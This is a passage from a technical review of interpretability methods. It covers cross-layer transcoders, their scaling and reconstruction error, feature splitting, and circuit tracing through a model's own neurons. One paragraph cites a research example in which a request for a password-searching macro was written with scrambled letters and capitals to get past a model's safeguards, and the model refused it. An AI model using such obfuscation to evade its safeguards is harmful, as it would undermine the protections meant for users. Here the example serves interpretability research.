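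Draye and colleagues also built a sparse kernel into *CLT-Forge*. The kernel is faster than ordinary multiplication only when few enough features are active, and the number of active features varies during training. With 32 times as many features per layer as the model has dimensions, the threshold is about 100 active features. Their run on Llama-3.2-1B fell below it about a third of the way through, so the library began with ordinary multiplication and switched to the kernel automatically.

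*CLT-Forge*'s other savings come from feature sharding and compressed activation storage, described in the previous section. Draye and colleagues found that storing activations is faster than regenerating them only if training uses them several times. Zhuo and colleagues regenerated theirs and drew random batches from a buffer of about 164,000 tokens. A group doing a single run on a large model can therefore do without *CLT-Forge*'s storage system.

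Draye and colleagues tested their library on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Across the two models, the CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They say these results match closed-source CLTs, but they don't give separate figures for each model or train PLTs for comparison. The library works on models of up to about a billion parameters, but whether it is efficient enough for a model ten times larger remains untested.

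They also tried to train directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned the whole replacement model, which brought its outputs closer to the original's but didn't raise the replacement score. For now, groups have to train for low reconstruction error and measure the quality of the graphs afterwards.

### Dividing active features among layers

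Another way to improve a CLT is to use its active features where they help most. Ameisen and colleagues train with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, and a penalty for activity. The final number of active features is hard to predict with this method, so reaching a chosen number can take several runs. TopK avoids this by keeping the same number of the strongest features in every layer, even though some layers are harder to reconstruct than others.

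Cross-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, sets one budget for the whole model. For each token, it works as follows:

1. The encoders compute how strongly every feature in every layer responds.
2. The method multiplies each response by the length of the feature's joined decoder vectors, to estimate how much the feature would write in total.
3. It ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360, an average of ten per layer.
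4. It sets the rest to zero, and the decoders reconstruct the MLP outputs from those that remain.

Zhuo and colleagues compared this with other methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 32,768 features per layer. They measured error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is close to the normalised reconstruction error but measures the target's size relative to its mean.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
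|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK keeps 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, which are among the hardest to reconstruct, and less than one on average in the last layer. It reconstructs the first 27 layers better than ordinary TopK does, but the last nine worse.

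On these measurements, the gain over ordinary TopK is small, at half a percentage point in error and 0.04 in replacement score, averaged over 100 prompts. The larger gain over JumpReLU is less convincing. In the JumpReLU version, 41% of features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions, which suggests that its settings were poor. Zhuo and colleagues also used a different penalty from the one in the original recipe. Lindsey and colleagues used the original penalty on GPT-2 and found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, although it needed more tuning. They also tried a budget shared across layers, but in their early results it was only competitive with ordinary TopK.

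For a group with the resources for only one training run, the main attraction is that the number of active features is set exactly from the outset. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

Cross-Layer TopK doesn't address hidden steps and may make them worse. Its ranking favours features that write to many layers, and features in early layers have the most layers to write to. Layer 3 keeps nearly 14 features even though it is easy to reconstruct.

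### Released transcoders

Using existing transcoders avoids training new ones. For each model family, the table lists the largest model with released transcoders, according to the sources discussed below.

| Model family | Largest with PLTs | Largest with CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 1B |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 8B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B, unconfirmed |

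The PLT column comes from the documentation of *circuit-tracer*. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues confirm that their release covers every layer of all five model sizes. The model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, part of the same release, lists CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. Zhuo and colleagues trained the Qwen3 CLT. BluelightAI has released others for Qwen3, but Hansen's announcement doesn't give the model sizes.

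CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B have been public since August 2025, when Lin (2025) announced them in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The GPT-OSS entry is less certain because it comes from a version of the *circuit-tracer* documentation published from a copy of the main project, which gives only the name of the download. Anyone who plans to use it should first check that the weights match the model.

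The gap is clearest in Gemma 3, because one team trained both kinds of transcoder with the same infrastructure. The largest model its PLTs cover is 27 times the size of the largest its CLTs cover. Limited compute is probably the reason, and Zhuo and colleagues also say it kept them from training a larger CLT.

Model size also makes open CLTs look more advanced than they are. The Qwen3 8B CLT has at most 1.2 million features, while the larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million. Qwen3 8B probably represents more concepts, but its CLT has fewer than half as many features. Someone who needs to trace an open model with more than 8 billion parameters will usually have to start with PLTs. Neither column includes a model with more than 27 billion.

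## Measuring what the replacement model misses as models and dictionaries grow

For a dictionary of a given width, the share of a model's computation that ends up in error nodes grows with the size of the model. A wider dictionary reduces that share. Published results often mix these two effects, because groups that move to a larger model usually also train a wider dictionary, for longer and on different text.

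### Measures of fit

Reconstruction error is the easiest measure to get, since training computes it anyway. It works best for comparing dictionaries with the same L0. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and GPT-4. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, SAEs with lower error reliably did less damage to the model's predictions.

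The link is weaker when L0 differs. The JumpReLU CLT trained by Zhuo and colleagues has a fairly high replacement score despite its high error. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through the graph.

Error should also be measured on the dictionary in the form people will use. Zhuo and colleagues tried BatchTopK, which sets one limit on the total number of active features across all the tokens in a training batch. Someone tracing a single prompt has no such batch, so the method switches to a fixed threshold for each feature. The unexplained variance was 27.0% during training, the lowest of any method they tried, but 29.0% on new text with the thresholds, which was worse than ordinary TopK.

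A harder test is to run the replacement model by itself and check whether its most likely next token matches the original's. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model matched on 50% of prompts. They drew the prompts at random from a public text collection and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens that almost any replacement would get right, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. It also leaves cases where a fairly small error could change the top token. The match rate rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

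The choice of measure can make the same dictionary look excellent or poor. Gao and colleagues put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the real activations. One common score compares the resulting drop in performance with the drop from setting the activations to zero, and on this score the SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. Yet GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Setting the activations to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. This SAE also replaced activations at only one layer, whereas a replacement model replaces every MLP.

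None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. They are useful for choosing between dictionaries, but a dictionary with a low average error can still fail on a particular prompt. To judge a single trace, a researcher needs that graph's replacement and completeness scores and the results of interventions on the original model.

### Anthropic's two largest dictionaries

The best-known comparison between a small and a large model comes from the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained:

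| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining text | pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Sparsity penalty | the same for every CLT size | higher for larger CLTs |

Haiku's CLT has nearly twice the error, despite having three times as many features and activating 2.7 times as many per token. This suggests that Haiku is much harder to reproduce, but the comparison doesn't establish a scaling law because it isn't controlled. The two runs differ in every row of the table as well as in the model, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

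More features, more active features and more training should all reduce error, so the gap would probably be larger if the two CLTs had matched in these respects. The difference in training text may have widened the gap, because Haiku's CLT also had to cover fine-tuning data, which the other CLT was not trained on.

Small models can have high error too. The CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B also left 20–30% of the variance unexplained, though the Llama CLT was small and had little training. An error of around 20% can therefore mean that the model is hard to reproduce, or that the dictionary is small or undertrained.

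### Larger models with the same dictionary

Isolating the effect of model size requires holding the dictionary's width and L0 fixed. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

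This result is for SAEs at a single layer, and transcoders may scale differently. The transcoders that McDougall and colleagues released would allow a similar test on much newer models. For every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, they trained transcoders with the same two widths, about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and the same two L0 targets, 10 and 100. Anyone with enough memory to run the models could compare the error of matching transcoders on the same text across a hundredfold increase in model size, including two models above 10 billion parameters. Fitted scaling laws for transcoders don't seem to cover models that large yet, and the one described below comes from a model with 8 billion parameters.

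### How much a wider dictionary helps

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs. With *n* features, of which *k* are active on each token:

error = *A*(*k*) · *n*^(−*α*(*k*)) + *B*(*k*)

*A*(*k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k*)

*α*(*k*) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln *k*

*B*(*k*) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first part of the error shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second part, the irreducible error *B*(*k*), doesn't depend on the dictionary's width. Including it made the formula fit the data much better. Increasing *k*, the number of active features, lowers *B*(*k*) and raises *α*(*k*), so widening the dictionary helps more. The formula holds only while *k* is much smaller than the width of the residual stream.

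With 128 active features per token, it gives these errors:

| Features | Error that width can reduce | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 15.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 17.7% | 27.7% |
| 17 million | 5.4% | 17.7% | 23.1% |

Making the dictionary 128 times wider reduces the total error by less than a third, and over three quarters of the remaining error is irreducible. The formula assumes that each SAE trains until it stops improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features, so doubling *n* required about three times as much compute.

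In a more recent study of CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues varied the width from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer with 360 active per token, then varied the number of active features from 180 to 720 at the largest width. Doubling the width reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. These are relative reductions, so unexplained variance of 27% would fall to about 24% with twice the width.

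At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times the width, or roughly 90 million features for this model. Even that estimate may be too low, because the fit has no term for irreducible error and covers only a fourfold range of widths, so it can't show whether the curve flattens further out. Every CLT was trained on the same 3.2 billion tokens. The loss had levelled off by then, but if the widest CLTs would have gained more from further training, the fit understates the benefit of width.

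Zhuo and colleagues argue that the effects of width and L0 can't be separated in Anthropic's earlier results. This is a fair criticism of the Haiku runs, where error and L0 both fell as the CLTs grew. On the 18-layer model, L0 stayed roughly constant, but Ameisen and colleagues trained wider CLTs for longer, so width and training length changed together.

Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs had lower error, and that the replacement model chose a different next token from the original model on fewer prompts. Features also scored higher on two interpretability measures that use a language model as the judge. Replacement and completeness scores improved substantially at first and then more slowly, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved them more than adding features did.

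The stated width of a dictionary can overstate how many features it uses, because some features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way without preventive measures. They also cite an earlier SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were still in use. With their preventive measures, 7% of the features in their own 16-million-feature SAE were dead. Comparisons of width should therefore count only live features.

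### Layers that improve slowly

Averaging unexplained variance over layers can hide much higher values in the middle of the model. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in every layer, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. A path through those layers is much more likely to end in an error node than one would expect from the average.

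In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured the error of 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Widening the dictionary reduced error most near the input and about five sixths of the way through the model, and least in the middle and at the end. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAEs five sixths of the way through, so their formula probably overstates how much extra width helps in the middle layers, which a replacement model also has to cover.

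Zaher and colleagues link the slow layers to the geometry of the model's activations. Some concepts don't lie along straight directions. Models can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle, for example. A few features active together can only produce points on a flat surface, which touches a curved surface at one point and gets farther from it on either side. More features can cover the curved surface with smaller flat pieces, but the number of pieces needed rises quickly if the surface has many dimensions.

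They tested this by training SAEs on 150 artificial datasets whose curvature and dimension they could set independently. The SAEs reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly. On the curved ones, dimension was the best predictor of how fast error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained at the largest width.

The evidence from real models is more limited. Only six layers had SAEs at enough widths to estimate an irreducible error, and that error was higher in layers with more curvature and higher dimension. The widest SAEs were also the furthest from fully trained, which could make the error level off even if more width would still help. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider SAE did worse than the narrower one at the same L0, probably because of training rather than geometry.

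The irreducible error can't be a strict mathematical limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with a feature for every possible direction could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token. Zaher and colleagues make the more modest claim that width reduces the remaining error only slowly over the range anyone can train. Gao and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that part of the activations is noise with no structure to learn. Under either explanation, a group considering a very wide dictionary can first train at least three widths on one middle layer to see whether the error is already levelling off.

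### Features that split

An infinitely wide dictionary would have no error but explain nothing, since each feature would represent a single pattern of activations. Real dictionaries move toward this extreme as they grow. A larger dictionary may have several narrow features where a small one has a single general feature, a problem called feature splitting.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features in larger CLTs tended to be less general. Such narrow features may each represent something real, such as a particular context in which "during" is likely, but a researcher usually wants to know only that the model is about to say the word.

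Splitting can also stop a general feature from responding to some of the examples its label covers. A feature for US cities might not respond to New York or Los Angeles because each has its own feature. A researcher who relies on the general feature's label would then wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognised New York as a city.

Grouping narrow features into supernodes works for a single prompt, though it takes time and loses detail. Comparing prompts is harder because two graphs may show the same mechanism through different features, so counting shared features would understate their similarity. A smaller dictionary has more general features but leaves more of the computation in error nodes, so the best dictionary for finding patterns across prompts may be smaller than the best one for explaining a single prompt in full.

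Ameisen and colleagues think the solution will require dictionaries that hold both general and narrow features. Matryoshka training, which McDougall and colleagues used for their SAEs, is an attempt at this. It trains the first features in the dictionary to give a good reconstruction without the rest, which helps keep them general.

### Errors that compound across layers

A CLT with 11.5% error may still match the original model's next token only about half the time, because that figure measures each layer's reconstruction when the CLT receives correct inputs from the original model. When the replacement model runs on its own, the first layer's error changes what the second layer receives. Some features then cross their thresholds when they shouldn't, and others fail to activate. Attention patterns can change too, because the replacement model computes them from the altered residual stream.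 Later layers receive inputs increasingly unlike the CLT's training data, so their errors tend to grow.

The local replacement model avoids this on the prompt it was built for, because adding the errors back gives every layer its correct input. The problem returns as soon as something changes. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects in later layers. They altered a feature in some tests and added a vector directly to the residual stream in others, keeping attention fixed in both models.

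One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalised error was about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, even an effect of the ideal size would have an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. So most of the error at this layer comes from differences in direction, and the sizes are roughly right.

In later layers, the directions drift apart gradually, but the sizes can become very inaccurate. In the largest CLTs, which have the widest dictionaries, the directions agreed slightly less and the errors in size were much greater. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, normalisation scales the residual stream back down when a change makes it larger, but in the local replacement model the scaling stays fixed. This could explain why the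 sizes drift, but not why they drift more with wider dictionaries, since all the dictionaries use the same frozen values.

PLTs had much the same problem. Their directions were about as accurate as those of CLTs, and their total error was lower one layer after the change. But in the largest PLT replacement models, errors built up slightly faster over the following layers.

Every other measure improved with width, so a group that chose a dictionary using only reconstruction error, interpretability and graph scores would pick the widest CLT. It would not notice that this CLT was no better than narrower ones at predicting the effects of interventions, and in some respects worse.

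Graphs still predict short-range effects fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence shown in the graph. An edge between nearby layers is therefore reasonable evidence of a real effect, but predictions of how strongly an early feature affects the output many layers later need a direct test in the original model.

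### Prompts dominated by error nodes

Because the local replacement model adds the errors back, even a transcoder with no features would match the original model exactly. The error term would then contain the MLP's entire output, with nothing to show what it represents or how the model computed it.

This makes little difference when features carry most of the influence, but on some prompts they don't. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for a macro that searches for passwords. The request was written with scrambled letters and capitals to get past the model's safeguards, but Haiku refused it. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace how the model recognised the request as harmful.

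They attribute this to the unusual text. A transcoder learns features for patterns in its training data, where scrambled words like these are rare. The original model can still interpret them, but it uses activations that the transcoder never learned to reproduce. This is a serious limitation for safety research, which often studies deliberately unusual inputs.

Readers can't detect such cases from the average error, and some published averages leave out extreme tokens. In both training and evaluation, Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the usual size, nearly all of which are the first token of a passage. Zaher and colleagues leave out the most extreme 5% at each end. Both exclusions are statistically reasonable because a few huge values can dominate a mean, but a graph has to include every token in its prompt.

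Training transcoders on text that resembles the prompts to be traced should help. Zhuo and colleagues include written reasoning and instruction-following data alongside ordinary pretraining text. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues start from the base models' transcoders and continue training on real user prompts with responses from the Gemma models. Neither choice guarantees good coverage of a new kind of input. Before computing any graphs, a group can check coverage with little compute by running a few dozen examples through the transcoders and measuring the error at each token and layer.

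## Tracing with the model's own neurons

Researchers can use the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes of the graph. These neurons produce the MLP's output, so there is no replacement to train and no reconstruction error that would require error nodes.

Researchers had mostly given up on tracing circuits through neurons because neurons are polysemantic. After Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, much of the work on circuits used learned features instead. Two claims from 2026 have reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. Later that year, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in modern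 models have one main meaning. Either claim could be true without the other, since a small circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can label, and clearly labeled neurons could form circuits too large to follow.

### What counts as a neuron

Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 at every token position. Like most recent models, it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two numbers, *g* and *u*, from the residual stream. The neuron applies a smooth function called SiLU to *g* and multiplies the result by *u* to get its activation, which can be positive or negative. The MLP then multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds up the results.

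Earlier studies often used the entries of this final sum as their "neurons" when comparing neurons with SAEs. Arora and colleagues argue that this made neurons look worse than they are. The sum has only 4,096 entries, and nothing in the architecture encourages a single entry to stand for anything in particular. By contrast, the model applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons. In their tests, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the sum.

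### How the method works

The method first runs the original model on a prompt and records every activation. It then makes the model linear around that prompt. It holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant, as in Ameisen and colleagues' method. Using neurons requires two more rules, because they replace the transcoder features that would otherwise handle the MLP's nonlinearity.

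The first rule deals with SiLU, which multiplies *g* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *g*. The method treats that number as a constant, *c*, so the neuron's activation becomes *c* · *g* · *u*.

This is still a product of two readings. The usual way of assigning credit multiplies each input by its gradient, which counts the product twice. Suppose *g* is 2, *u* is 3 and *c* is 0.88, which gives an activation of about 5.3. Each reading would get credit for the full 5.3, making the total 10.6. The "half rule" therefore halves the gradient through each reading, so that each gets about 2.65. With this rule, the total credit stays the same as it passes back through the layers.

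The method can now score each neuron by its contribution to the output:

score(*v*) = activation of *v* × gradient of the output with respect to *v*

This rule, called RelP, scores every neuron at every position in a single backward pass. The older alternative, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's activation in small steps and averages the gradient across those steps. It took ten backward passes in this study and still gave larger circuits.

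Next, the method discards neurons with small scores. In their case studies, Arora and colleagues take the sum of the five highest logits as the output and keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of that sum. More than 200 neurons can pass this test, because influence that passes through several layers is counted once in each layer. As written, the formula keeps only positive scores, so it would drop a neuron that strongly suppresses the likely outputs. The researchers also exclude 12 neurons by hand.

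Finally, the method computes each edge between surviving neurons by multiplying the source's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to the source. It blocks gradients through the MLPs in between so that the edge measures only the direct effect. Choosing the nodes first saves a lot of computation because only a few hundred neurons need incoming edges. The published code computes these gradients one at a time, which leaves much of the GPU idle.

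The original model does all the forward computation, so there is no reconstruction error. But the linear version is still an approximation, and the graph misses the effect if changing an early neuron would substantially change *c* in a later one. The equal split between *g* and *u* is a convention that makes the credit add up, but one reading may matter much more than the other in a particular neuron.

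### How small the circuits are

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. The model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers like", and has to prefer the correct form of a verb. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural versions to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They scored each neuron using the change in its activation between the two versions.

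They then tested each circuit in the original model in two ways. First, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Second, they did the same to the neurons inside the circuit and checked whether the preference disappeared. They call the second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

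About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP eliminated the difference. Neurons also did well when the researchers found the circuits without paired sentences, which matters because most real prompts have no natural counterpart. The researchers report further support from results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

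This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but only for a simple behaviour. Choosing between "is" and "are" depends on one fact about the subject. The SAEs were also fairly small, with about 33,000 features per layer, and wider SAEs might have produced smaller circuits.

Even with few nodes, the graph has too many edges for anyone to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the model's preference.

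### Finding Texas between Dallas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known examples on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The cut-off left 257 neurons. A language model had written descriptions of the neurons for an earlier project, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

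They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For instance, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model output the capitals of other states.

In most of 50 questions of this kind, scaling just one "say a capital" neuron by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The model had apparently computed the state but no longer went on to produce its capital.

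Each node in a neuron graph is part of the original model, so the graph can't move a computation to another layer the way a CLT can. The Texas neurons are therefore fairly direct evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

The example is weaker evidence that neuron graphs are easy to read. The researchers knew from the earlier study which groups to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their explanation. Some labels fit only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the intervention strength separately for each group, so the results don't show how much each group matters at its normal strength.

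### Why an earlier test favoured transcoders

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had also compared transcoders with neurons, and the neurons did clearly worse on both interpretability and graph scores. The two studies seem to disagree, but they tested different things:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons they kept | those with activations above a threshold | those with the largest estimated effect on the output |
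| What they compared neurons with | CLTs and PLTs | SAEs |
| Text | short passages | sentences built from four templates |
| What they measured | interpretability, replacement and completeness scores | the original model's behaviour after ablation |

How the neurons are chosen probably explains much of the difference in graph quality. A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance, because its effect also depends on what it writes and whether later layers use that output. A threshold on activation can keep strongly active neurons that are irrelevant to the answer and drop weakly active ones that determine it. The dropped neurons' contributions then count as error, which lowers the replacement and completeness scores.

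Arora and colleagues make a fair criticism of the earlier baseline. Ameisen and colleagues could have kept their gradient-based method and replaced only the CLT features with neurons, which would have shown what the CLT itself adds. But Arora and colleagues don't measure this either, because their benchmark includes no transcoders.

It also does not contradict the earlier finding on interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to rate how interpretable individual units were, whereas the agreement test measures only how many units a circuit needs. A circuit of 200 neurons can pass that test even if no one can interpret its neurons.

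A fairer comparison would build neuron and transcoder graphs for the same varied prompts, prune them to the same number of nodes, and count everything pruned as error. A neuron graph that keeps every neuron has no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores are perfect by construction and don't measure its quality.

### Do most neurons have one meaning?

Cammarata published his essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026, and the newsletter thezvi reprints long extracts. From "preliminary audits" of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related functions. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, since a gated neuron can respond to one thing when positive and another when negative.

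He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and names Kimi K3, a very large open model. Goodfire had already described recording activations from a trillion-parameter model in a February 2026 post, but recording activations doesn't show what they mean. The evidence for the largest models is due in a technical companion paper. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the essay, so the figures for Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3 are still provisional.

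The estimates depend on judgements about what a neuron's examples have in common. Cammarata's main illustration is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, though researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words too.

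Cammarata also counts a neuron as having one main job if its meaning has expanded from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of what researchers had attributed to superposition.

### The 1.7% baseline

Some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023. Cammarata was then working at OpenAI on a project that used language models to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the project interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200.

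GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller than Qwen3-32B, so part of the difference could come from the models. A better comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error for that figure is usually no more than four percentage points either way.

GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard, and both have changed. Cammarata now works with much more capable AI tools. The 2023 project had one language model write an explanation and another use it to predict the neuron's activations, so a neuron with a clear meaning could fail because the explanation was poor. The new figure counts neurons judged to have one main meaning, which is an easier standard than predicting when and how strongly a neuron will be active. thezvi also concludes that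 the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement.

### Objections to the neuron claims

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection seems right for at least some of the examples. If a researcher can group "iy" with "do it yourself" after seeing how the two are connected, it's hard to say which neurons wouldn't count as having a single meaning.

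Even a justified grouping can mislead someone reading a circuit graph. If the graph labels the "do it yourself" neuron "iy", a reader would look for those letters in the prompt and might not find them. The label has to cover what the neuron does on the prompt being traced, including any offshoots of its main pattern.

Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can give a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might do something quite different, and dangerous, when a neuron for socks is also active. Cammarata instead expects each neuron someone understands to make its neighbours easier to understand. Labels alone can't settle this. A stronger test would use them to predict how the model will behave when certain neurons are active together, then check the predictions on new prompts.

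An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi considers the work important but thinks some readers exaggerated its significance. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is sympathetic but says Cammarata may be wrong about the finding, or only about what it means.

### What neurons don't solve

Far more neurons than features are active on each token. In a gated MLP, almost every neuron has a nonzero activation, so Llama 3.1 8B has close to 459,000 active neurons per token, compared with a few hundred active features in Haiku's largest CLT. The exploratory forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in Gemma 2 2B are active 10–25% of the time even when weak activations are excluded.

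Neuron graphs therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, and the discarded neurons cause some of the same problems as error nodes. Each may contribute very little, but together they can matter. A researcher can lower the cut-off to see which neurons were missing, which isn't possible with an error node, but this makes the graph larger. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit already has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system, covered in a later section, that groups and describes neurons automatically.

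A concept can also be spread over many neurons, even if each neuron has one main function. Most of the groups in the Dallas example needed several neurons, and a researcher who finds only some of them will underestimate the concept's effect. Superposition also still occurs. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes tests on open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, in which the vectors for different tokens overlapped at the output layer. This doesn't contradict Cammarata, because the output layer is not made of MLP neurons, but it shows that models pack many meanings into a limited space. The residual stream that neurons read from and write to is also limited, with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

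A neuron's role can depend on distant text as well. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the tokens that activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also influenced predictions much later in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position. A label based on the few words around a neuron's strongest activations can therefore miss both the activation's cause and its effect.

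Attention is as much of a problem as with transcoders, because this method freezes attention patterns too.

Despite these problems, neurons are a sensible first choice for a model that has no released transcoders. *ADAG* repeats some of its analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is larger than any model in the earlier table of released transcoders. A group can find the neurons with the most influence on an answer and test them by intervention before deciding whether to train a dictionary.

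## Computing an attribution graph for a longer prompt

If a prompt becomes 20 times longer, its attribution graph has about 20 times as many nodes and 400 times as many possible edges. The complete graph for a few dozen tokens fits easily on one GPU, but at a thousand tokens it is too big for an H100. Researchers who trace longer prompts therefore compute only part of the graph, and their findings depend on how they choose that part.

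### How the graph grows

For a prompt of *T* tokens, the graph has about *T* × L0 feature nodes, where L0 is the number of active features per token across all layers. It also has one error node per layer for each token, one node for each token of the prompt, and a few logit nodes.

An edge can only run to a later layer, and to the same position or a later one. About a quarter of all ordered pairs of nodes meet both conditions, so the number of possible edges still grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table is calculated for an L0 of 235, the value for Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest CLT, and leaves out error nodes.

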